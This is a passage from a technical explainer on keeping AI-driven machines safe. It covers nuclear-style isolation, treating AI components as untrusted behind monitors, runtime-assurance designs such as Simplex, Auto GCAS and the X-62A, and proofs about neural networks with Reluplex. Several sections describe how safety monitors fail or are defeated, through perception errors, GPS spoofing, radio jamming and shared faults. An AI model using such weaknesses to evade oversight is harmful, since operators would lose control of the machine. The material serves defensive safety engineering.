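Sandia has offered these methods to other fields. *A thematic approach to system safety* describes a general process, based on Sandia's weapons work, for designing safer systems. Brewer wrote *Nuclear safety design principles & the concept of independence*, the paper behind the 2014 slides, partly to show how engineers could use the principles in other high-consequence fields. Its abstract does not mention AI or autonomy, so the harbour survey boat examples that follow are analogies, not Sandia's proposals.

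| Principle | In a nuclear weapon | On the survey boat (analogy) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A barrier keeps electrical energy away from the detonators | Engine power runs through a relay that the AI's computer cannot close by itself |
| Incompatibility | A stronglink opens only for a pattern that accidents are unlikely to produce | Autonomy mode starts only after a person inserts a coded key |
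| Inoperability | A weaklink fails before the barrier does | A spring opens the relay if its power supply fails |
| Independence | A flaw in one stronglink leaves the other working | A contact sensor with its own battery can cut the engine if the camera, computer and radio all fail |

The relay could also serve as a physical interlock, a device that prevents a dangerous action under certain conditions. For example, lowering the boarding ladder could break the engine circuit. The system would not need software to recognise a swimmer on the ladder, so an error in the learned detector could not restart the propeller.

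For functions that need software, isolation means separating critical code from the rest. The boat's designers could put the "stop engine" program on its own processor, with its own memory and power supply. The navigation computer could request a stop but could not change the program or delay it by overloading the processor. Reviewers could then read and test a few hundred lines of conventional code, which they can't usefully do with a neural network. The separation is inadequate if the stop program relies only on the AI's list of detected objects to detect swimmers, because neither system would respond to a swimmer missing from that list.

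Brewer suggests checking for this problem by asking whether changing the signal that operates one safety feature would also require engineers to modify the other. On the boat, if replacing the camera would mean adjusting both the navigation software and the emergency stop, the two share a weakness. A shutdown path that doesn't depend on the AI needs its own sensor, power and connection to the engine.

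A coded key could have helped in the June 2025 towing accident, in which a mistaken message unlocked a drone boat's autonomy mode. The key would not stop someone from deliberately inserting it at the wrong time. It also would not help if the navigation computer stored the code, because a software fault could then send the correct signal.

Incompatibility has a more basic limit on autonomous machines. A weapon's designers can make a genuine firing signal unlike anything an accident produces. But when a learned component wrongly tells the boat to turn left by ten degrees, it sends the same signal as when that turn is correct. A special signal can therefore protect rare, serious steps such as starting a mission or releasing a weapon, but not ordinary steering.

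### What Sandia has written about autonomy

*Autonomy and Complexity at Sandia* (2017), Sandia National Laboratories' summary of a workshop with five universities, suggests in a footnote that the "Always-Never" principle is likely to be relevant to most autonomous systems. The summary lists research questions, such as how people can know that a machine is doing what it should and how a machine could report its uncertainty while it is working, but it does not turn the principle into a design.

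Philip Heermann, a Sandia robotics manager, gave a more practical account in slides published with Salton (2019), which compare an elevator with an autonomous car. An elevator has redundant cables, two kinds of brake and a shock absorber at the bottom of the shaft, so a fault in its controls need not be fatal. In Heermann's diagram of the car, deep learning is among the sensors, controls and actuators, with no comparable mechanical protection. Like MIL-STD-882E, Heermann puts designing out a hazard first, and argues that designers can build some of a machine's "knowledge" into its physical structure, which reduces how much the software has to do correctly.

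Sandia has built robots for dangerous work, including systems for dismantling munitions, handling stored nuclear material and coating F-117 stealth aircraft. According to the slides, several ran for decades. The coating robot combined automatic path planning with redundant collision detection. These machines are evidence that Sandia can make automation dependable in a controlled workplace, but they are weaker evidence about learned components in open surroundings, where a system may encounter swimmers or ferries.

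### Automatic control of reactors

Nuclear reactors are a closer comparison than weapons because they run continuously and need constant adjustment. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that in 2026 engineers at Purdue University changed a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first in the US. The experiment used a real reactor, but automatic control does not require AI, so the result alone is not evidence about learned components.

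Microsoft has committed $60 million to a partnership with the Department of Energy whose aims include automating reactor control and reducing licensing paperwork at the national laboratories (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*). The funding does not show that an AI controller is safe. Lauren Fortier, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is working on remote operation and autonomous control of nuclear plants, partly to lower costs (Apte, 2026, *Working to automate nuclear plant operations*).

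Valiaveedu (2026), also at MIT, proposes in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* to protect a plant from its AI with a "Guardian Angel", a conventional system with predictable behaviour that runs alongside the AI. The AI would optimise the plant in ordinary conditions. When the risk rose, control would switch to traditional equipment, such as the reactor protection system, which shuts a reactor down, or emergency diesel generators. Valiaveedu proposes this design without testing it, and says the nuclear industry makes little use of even conventional digital control systems.

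### Treating the AI as untrusted

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published a fuller version of this approach in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard. The report is a contractor's advice, and nuclear sites are not required to follow it. It starts from the premise that engineers are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in an AI component itself. It therefore advises them to justify the whole system around the component, as they do with other "lower trust components".

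Adelard describes three arguments that a site could make for using such a component:

- The system stays safe whatever the AI does.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people would prevent it.
- Some risk remains, but the AI prevents or reduces more serious risks.

The first argument needs a hard limit on what the AI can do. For example, an AI component might adjust the flow of cooling water while a mechanical stop on the valve keeps the flow between 40 and 60 litres per second. If analysts can show that every flow in this range is safe, they don't need to know whether the AI chose the best one. They must also consider combinations and sequences, because swinging the valve between its limits every second might damage a pipe even though each setting is safe. Adelard points out that a random number generator could pass the same safety test, so the site would still have to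 show that the AI is worth using.

The second argument often relies on a monitor, a simpler system that watches for danger and intervenes. Adelard describes three kinds.

| What the monitor checks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's surroundings and inputs | Is there enough light for the camera? | Designers may be unable to define every suitable image |
| The AI's internal state | Does the network report low confidence? | The warning comes from the component that may be wrong |
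| The AI's outputs and their effects | Is the vehicle leaving its permitted area? | Strict limits can remove much of the benefit of using AI |

The third kind is closest to Sandia's approach, because the monitor can check a simple physical fact without relying on the network. Adelard's examples, proposed specifically for AI in the nuclear industry, include geofencing, which restricts a vehicle to a mapped area, limits on a robot's range of movement, and interlocks on cooling valves. Adelard also warns against relying heavily on monitors to detect inputs unlike the training data, and notes that some AI may be so complex that only another AI system could monitor it. Deciding when a monitor should intervene is a separate design problem.

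Engineers need to check even an AI that only analyses records before treating it as harmless. It may have no connection to the shutdown equipment, but an operator could leave a faulty pump running because of its report. Adelard therefore requires a careful demonstration that the AI cannot affect a safety function through people's actions either.

Adelard recommends that regulators begin with AI that advises people or has limited control, such as operating one valve. Without major progress in assurance, Adelard expects fully autonomous AI to be acceptable only where it does not affect safety or where outside constraints make all its possible behaviour safe. A robot in an enclosed space might qualify, but a driverless vehicle on a public road would be much harder to justify.

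### Machines with no single safe state

A nuclear weapon has one safe state, in which it cannot detonate, and it spends almost its whole life in that state. This is why a weaklink can permanently destroy part of the weapon. After a crash, the weapon should be unable to detonate.

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent. Cutting its engine starts a descent, which may or may not be safe depending on height, weather and what lies below. Circling, returning to base or landing in a field might be better, but each needs working sensors and controls. The passive protection that weapon designers prefer is therefore not enough, and the aircraft needs an active system that can still fly it. The survey boat has a similar difficulty when it crosses in front of a ferry.

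Reactors fall between these cases. Control rods can stop the chain reaction, but the fuel still produces about 6 per cent of its full power as heat just afterwards, so cooling must continue. That is one reason Valiaveedu's examples include emergency generators as well as a shutdown system.

A conventional system can protect a reactor without being able to do the AI's job, because it only has to shut the plant down and cool it. Where no such simple response is possible, Adelard expects the AI will probably have to hand over to a person, since a conventional substitute is unlikely to exist. The person would then have to notice the problem and act in time, which the operator in Tempe failed to do.

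Adelard accepts that the safe state depends on the application. For example, a face-recognition lock could refuse entry whenever confidence in a match is low. This keeps intruders out but could delay a firefighter, so designers have to decide which error is worse before they can define "fail safe".

The weapon limits do not transfer directly either. A limit of one in a million per accident is strict because accidents are rare, but a learned component makes mistakes all the time. In the earlier example, the mine-hunting vehicle's network made about 1,080 wrong decisions an hour. If one in a million of them led to danger, the vehicle would have a dangerous failure about every 926 hours, or 39 days of continuous operation.

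## How can a system be kept safe while its AI is making mistakes?

A vehicle whose learned component is wrong hundreds of times an hour can still avoid accidents if something else takes over before a wrong decision causes harm. In runtime assurance, software monitors a system while it operates and overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit. The software does more than a nuclear-style interlock, which only blocks an action. It has to predict where a moving machine is heading and then steer, brake or climb.

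### A main controller, a monitor and a backup

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. Its main controller performs the task and can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. The backup controller is a simple, checked program that may do little more than brake. A monitor tracks the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and a switching rule determines which controller operates it.

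*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes one cycle of this process. The main controller proposes a command, and the monitor uses a model of the vehicle to calculate where the command would take the vehicle by the next cycle. If the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from there, the command goes through; otherwise, the backup's command replaces it.

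The monitor has to look ahead because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor must therefore permit only a smaller set of states, called $S$ here, from which the backup can still save the vehicle.

Engineers have to prove that no state in $S$ breaks a safety limit, and that the backup keeps the vehicle in $S$ from any starting point in it. When a cycle begins with the vehicle in $S$, the main controller's command goes through only if it leads to another state in $S$. Otherwise the backup acts, which also leads to a state in $S$. The next cycle therefore begins in $S$ too, so a vehicle that starts in $S$ stays there indefinitely.

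This argument doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its commands. It holds even if the controller is faulty or hacked, and engineers can replace the controller without repeating the proof. They need to prove properties of the monitor, the switching rule, the backup and the model of the vehicle, but not of the neural network. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, because a car that keeps handing over to its brakes may be safe but won't reach its destination.

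Engineers can work out $S$ in advance as a formula or a map. This is often too difficult for complicated machines, so the monitor instead simulates the backup's manoeuvre during operation and checks that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. The simulation is likely to be less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s² and take 0.2 seconds to respond. The distance it needs to stop is

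$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.2 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 12 \text{ m}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay and $a$ the deceleration. The backup must therefore act at least 12 metres from an obstacle, whatever the main controller wants to do.

Now suppose the sensor overstates the distance by 3 metres. When it reads 12, the obstacle is only 9 metres away. The vehicle covers 2 metres before the brakes respond and has 7 metres left for braking, so it hits the obstacle at

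$$\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 7} \approx 5.5 \text{ m/s}$$

The monitor, switching rule and brakes all worked as designed, but the monitor's reading was in $S$ while the vehicle was not, so the guarantee depends on perception. Even small errors matter, because a braking vehicle loses the most speed per metre just before it stops. An error of 1 metre or an extra 0.1 seconds of delay would each lead to an impact at 3.2 m/s.

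If engineers know that the sensor never overstates distance by more than 3 metres, they can make the backup act at 15 metres. But a detector that misses an obstacle completely in effect reports an infinite distance, which no margin can correct. The monitor therefore needs a source of information that doesn't fail when the main controller's does.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose AI models. They warn that sensor noise and distribution shift still affect the scene description that later safety checks rely on.

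### Changing the command as little as possible

Switching suddenly to full braking can wear out the machine and alarm its passengers. If the vehicle then hovers near the boundary of $S$, control may flick back and forth between the two controllers. A safety filter avoids this by adjusting the main controller's command gradually. It suits systems whose motion has the form

$$x' = f(x) + g(x)u$$

The table explains the symbols, using the delivery vehicle but ignoring the delay in its brakes.

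| Symbol | Meaning | For the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | The state of the system | Distance to the obstacle $d$ and speed $v$ |
| $x'$ | How fast the state is changing | The rates of change of $d$ and $v$ |
| $u$ | The command | Acceleration, negative when braking |
| $f(x)$ | How the state changes if the command is zero | $d$ shrinks by $v$ metres each second |
| $g(x)$ | How the command affects the state | $u$ changes the speed directly |
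| $h(x)$ | The safety margin, which is zero or more in the safe set | $d - v^2/10$, the distance left over after a full stop |
| $\nabla h$ | How much $h$ changes when each part of the state changes | 1 for distance, $-v/5$ for speed |
| $\alpha$ | An increasing function that is zero at zero | $\alpha(h) = h$, an arbitrary choice |

Many times a second, the filter chooses the command closest to the desired one, $u_{\text{des}}$, that satisfies a safety condition:

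$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot (f + gu) + \alpha(h) \geq 0$$

The term $\nabla h \cdot (f + gu)$ is the rate at which the safety margin is changing. The condition lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. When $h$ reaches zero, $\alpha(h)$ is also zero, so the margin can't shrink any further and the vehicle can't leave the safe set. For the delivery vehicle, the condition becomes

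$$u \leq 5\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 10 m/s, this gives the following limits.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the main controller commands a steady speed, the filter does nothing until the obstacle is 20 metres away, then begins to brake gently. A simple switch would wait until 10 metres and brake fully. Doubling $\alpha$ would delay the first braking until 15 metres but make the stop harder, so designers use $\alpha$ to balance early intervention against abrupt intervention.

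Engineers also need to prove that an acceptable command always exists. One does here, because the limit never falls below −5 m/s² while $h$ is zero or more, and the brakes can deliver that. On a wet road where the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s², the filter could command braking that the vehicle cannot produce. Engineers can allow for this by calculating $h$ for the worst road conditions they expect. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no solution.

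### The ground-collision system on fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out in an F-16 during a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the jet level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

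Auto GCAS is a monitor and backup for a human main controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take in one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, and compares this path with a digital terrain map. When the path plus a margin touches the terrain, the system performs the manoeuvre.

Published totals of the aircraft it has saved differ:

| Source | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
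|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* | 12 F-16s | 13 |
| EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* | 12 F-16s and three F-22s | Not stated |

The first two pages are undated, so they may reflect different times. Counting a save also requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easiest when the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science describes two such cases over a Nevada range, where the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped finish it.

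*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98 per cent of these F-16 deaths, though this figure describes the system's capability, not a measured reduction. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Weber expects it to protect more than 3,200 of those jets eventually.

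The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground from various angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to make the system wait until the pilot had less than 1.5 seconds left to start a recovery that would clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

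Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, or when a part that supports it has failed. If it stayed active with a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Keeping the backup inactive prevents it from causing a crash, but leaves the pilot unprotected until the fault clears.

### The X-62A

The X-62A, a modified F-16, lets the US Air Force Test Pilot School try the same approach with an AI as the main controller. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the AI learned to dogfight in billions of simulations and, starting in late 2022, flew 21 other test missions before its first mock dogfights. DARPA's *ACE* reports that these fights, against a piloted F-16, took place in 2023 and that more followed in 2024.

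Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently, but Edwards Air Force Base says they never had to during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. The results are encouraging, but the fights were too few to establish a low failure rate, and their outcomes are classified. The aircraft also carried trained pilots ready to intervene, which an uncrewed fighter would not have.

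The tests gave better evidence of how quickly engineers can change a main controller when a separate system protects the aircraft. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited the X-62A's "safety trip system" with letting the team update the aircraft's AI and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems. Such flights are necessary because simulation is imperfect. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues in early flights, but some differences from the simulated results.

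Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed a comparable layer, Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments (TACE), for uncrewed vehicles on test ranges. It sits between the experimental software and the autopilot and takes over if the vehicle is about to break a limit such as the edge of the range.

### A backup that nobody has proved

Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, but they may not be able to build one for fast machines with complicated motion. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking individual plans during operation.

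The machine always stores one plan, a sequence of commands that the monitor has already found safe. In each cycle, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup extends it into a full plan that ends somewhere safe. The monitor simulates this new plan. If the new plan is safe, it replaces the stored one, and the machine carries out its first command. If the new plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the stored plan. The machine therefore stays safe even when both controllers are wrong, as long as the monitor and its model of the machine are right and the machine starts with a safe plan.

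Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system's designers had analysed it mainly with two aircraft. The monitor required the F-16s to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with black-box Simplex |
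|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe by themselves but pushed the jets much further off course than necessary. With 15, the monitored jets formed a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

Computing time could limit this design. On the laptop used for the tests, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating 15 aircraft one after another would be less than four times faster than real time, so the system could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. The jets would stay safe by following their stored plan, but the plan would take over from the main controller more often.

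Mehmood and colleagues also allowed for sensor error in a simulation of seven small robots. The monitor calculated every position each robot could reach, given the uncertainty in its position and speed, instead of a single path. The calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds. The range of possible positions widened with time, so a monitor that looks further ahead has to keep the robots further apart.

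### Trials on physical machines

A proof about the monitor is of little use if a crash or an attack on the AI's computer also disables the monitor. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran the AI and the monitor on one chip but separated them with a hypervisor, software that gives each side its own processors, memory and devices. The monitor also switched to the backup if the neural network's output was late.

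In the first trial, a neural network balanced a pole on a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an index that was zero at perfect balance and reached one at the edge of the region from which the backup could recover. The backup took over when the index reached one and returned control only when it fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network began to lose control of the pole and the backup rebalanced it.

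Strictly, the monitor should have checked the predicted next state, because one bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery. Nesti and colleagues skipped this check because time and computing power were tightly limited. They also thought their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they never saw the problem in tests. Skipping the check was probably reasonable for a pole on a bench, but it meant the proof did not fully cover the machine they built.

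In their second trial, a neural network drove a small rover in a corridor, while the safety side used only lidar distances. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safety side limited it first to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

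Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the network could command. The rover weaved, but the speed limits held it back and it finished the course. Because the corridor was only about two metres wide, they had kept the side safety margins small to avoid constant false stops. They justified this by noting that the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. The attack made that assumption false, and one successful run does not show that the side margins are adequate at 2 metres per second.

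### Letting the safety layer use the AI's output

A monitor that works without the AI may be too crude to be useful. An earlier design called Perception Simplex uses a conventional lidar program to stop a car when the AI misses an obstacle. Engineers can calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance to guarantee that the program detects it. But the program does not detect lane markings, so a parked car in the next lane can trigger an emergency stop.

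In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the safety layer use the AI's estimate of where the lanes are. The car brakes hard for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores those further away. They tested each design in 10 driving simulator runs in which they made the AI miss a parked obstacle.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
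|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The safety layer was also set up to warn the planner about the missed obstacle before overriding it. In a separate simulator whose planner could use such warnings, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

Safety engineers normally don't allow a safety layer to rely on AI output. Bansal and colleagues argue that it may use output from an AI function that is independent of the one it guards against, meaning that neither function feeds into the other. A layer that guards against obstacle detector faults could therefore use lane detection, but not an earlier processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could mislead both the detector and its backup.

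This definition is weaker than statistical independence. The tests used TransFuser++, a single model that estimates both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. In the Fail2Drive tests, the same model drove into a wall printed with a picture of a road. A separate lidar program should detect such a wall, but the picture could also distort the model's lane estimate, so that the wall appears to be outside the car's lane.

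The mathematics in the paper shows what this could cost. Suppose that both functions fail. Let $f_1$ be the chance that the lane error causes an accident directly, $f_2$ the chance that an unprotected missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The overall chance of an accident is then

- $f_1$ with Perception Simplex
- $f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3$ with Synergistic Simplex
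- $f_1 + f_2 - f_1f_2$ with the AI alone.

With invented values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, the results are 10, 46 and 82 per cent. The extra risk is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues call it, only if lane errors rarely mislead the safety layer or the two functions rarely fail together. Their proof excludes double failures, and the simulator tests assume correct lane detection. The design also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, although its guarantee still holds for vehicles moving away. The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road, as in Tempe.

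### False alarms, geofences and places to stop

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the backup does. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift door. A door that reopens when nobody is there wastes a few seconds, so its designers can make it very sensitive, but an unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS interrupts a fighter's mission.

A geofence, a boundary on a map that a vehicle must not cross, looks like an easier limit to enforce because no camera has to recognise anything. The monitor still has to act early. A drone flying at speed $v$ and turning at a bank angle $\phi$ follows a circle of radius

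$$R = \frac{v^2}{9.81 \tan\phi}$$

A drone flying at 50 metres per second in a 30-degree bank has a turn radius of about 440 metres. If it is heading straight for the fence, it must start turning at least that far away, and further in a tailwind. The monitor also needs an accurate position for the drone. If an enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals, the drone can cross the real boundary while its calculated position remains inside.

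Two safety limits can also conflict. If a drone is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, a design with a separate backup for each limit may steer it away from the ground first and then let it cross the geofence. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, although Hobbs and colleagues say that integration costs much more and takes longer. Weber describes an integrated system that protects against collisions with the ground and with other aircraft.

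The proof also requires a safe state that the backup can reach. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so designers often use a circle in clear airspace as its safe state. The proof treats the aircraft as able to circle indefinitely, although its fuel will run out. Mehmood and colleagues make the more modest claim that circling gives people time to intervene. Over a crowded city or in contested airspace, even a temporary safe state may not exist, and runtime assurance cannot create one.

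### Targeting rules

Some rules are hard to turn into a boundary. The function $h$ has to convert measurements into a number that is negative whenever the action is forbidden. This works for distance, height and speed. The law of war, though, depends on conditions that no sensor measures directly. It forbids attacks on civilians and surrendering soldiers, as well as attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

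Engineers can enforce limits that are easier to measure, rather than train a second neural network to judge the AI's decisions, because the second network would make the same kind of mistakes as the first. For example, software could block a weapon from firing outside a marked area, after a set time, more than twice, or without a coded approval from a person. These limits reduce the harm a faulty weapon can do, but they don't make an attack lawful, because a weapon could obey all of them and still fire at a bus that its network mistook for a missile launcher.

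For a weapon, the backup is simple because it can usually just hold its fire, but specifying when it should do so is hard. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems.

### Stop commands when communications fail

A person watching from a distance may notice a mistake that no written boundary covers and can order the machine to stop, but the order won't arrive if the radio link has failed. To guard against this, designers can have the control station send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and program the machine to switch to its backup when the signal stops. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same kind of check between components inside a machine.

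The designers then have to decide how many missed signals to tolerate. Suppose the station sends one signal a second and 10 per cent are lost at random. A machine that stops after three misses in a row would stop needlessly about every 18 minutes. One that stops after five would do so about every 31 hours, but a real fault would have two more seconds to do damage. In practice, losses come in bursts, such as when a boat passes behind a ship, so needless stops would probably be more common.

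If systems are set to stop when they lose their link, an enemy can stop a whole fleet at once by jamming the signal. Stopping may also be dangerous in itself, as it was for the Navy's drifting drone boats. A boat that loses its link might therefore leave the area along a planned route, while a weapon might keep flying but lose its permission to fire.

A submerged vehicle may have no continuous link to its operators, so they can give it permission that expires, for example after an hour, and require it to surface for renewal. In Scharre's terms, the expiry limits how long a failure can continue before someone can correct it. During that hour, only the vehicle's own monitor and backup can stop it.

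## What can be proved mathematically about a neural network?

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a neural network, or a model of the whole system, satisfies a stated property. Unlike testing, a proof covers every input in a defined range, including inputs that nobody thought to try. Verification requires analyzing the network or the system model, whereas a monitor and a backup controller can protect a machine even if nobody understands its network.

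### The exact question

Let $f$ be the network, $X$ a set of inputs and $Y$ a set of safe outputs. The property to prove is

$$\text{for every } x \in X, \quad f(x) \in Y$$

For a network that controls a boat's speed, $X$ might contain every sensor reading with an obstacle 20 to 50 metres ahead, and $Y$ every command that slows the boat. A verification tool searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. If it finds one, the property is false and engineers can examine that specific failure. If it proves that there is none, the property holds. The tool may also run out of time before it can determine whether the property holds.

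Many networks consist of units that each calculate a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs and output $\max(0, z)$. A unit is active if its sum is positive, and it then passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. For any fixed combination of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly. But $n$ units have $2^n$ possible combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

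An exact search works through these combinations and discards as many as it can. A faster method starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of each unit, layer by layer. The true output always lies inside the final range, so the property is proved if that range falls within $Y$. If the range is too wide, the method can fail to prove a property that is true.

### A network small enough to check by hand

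Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, and a network with two units computes

$$y = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

Engineers want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. Simple interval bounds put $x_1 - x_2$ between −1 and 1, so the first unit outputs at most 1. The second unit also outputs at most 1, so $y \leq 2$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that $y \leq 1$, because $y$ could reach 2 only if each input were larger than the other, which is impossible.

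Splitting the problem removes this impossible case. If $x_1 \geq x_2$, the second unit outputs zero and $y = x_1 - x_2 \leq 1$. If $x_2$ is larger, the first unit outputs zero and $y = x_2 - x_1 \leq 1$. The property therefore holds, but the tool had to solve two problems instead of one. Each further split can double the number of problems, so 30 splits can produce more than a billion.

Many modern tools first bound each unit with a straight line instead of a fixed number. If $z = x_1 - x_2$, the first unit never exceeds $(z+1)/2$ and the second never exceeds $(1-z)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $z$ and gives exactly 1, which proves the property without a split. This takes more computation than intervals because the tool carries a formula for each unit. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the units' true outputs build up from layer to layer, so the tool often still has to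 split.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu system advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft computers. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder") and the speeds of both. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points.

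Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to check these networks. Previous specialised tools could handle networks of only about 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method for solving linear inequalities (unrelated to the Simplex architecture). It temporarily allows mismatches between a unit's input and output, then repairs them. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

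| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
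| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | Not stated |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the new advice is the same or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. On further review, this behaviour was judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the requirement had been badly chosen.

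Larger input ranges took much longer to check. Around one test point, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same when each input changed by up to 0.01, and four hours when each input changed by up to 0.1.

These results have two limits. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct answer. The properties also concern only the network's advice, and proving that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision requires a model of how both aircraft move.

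### The 2026 competition

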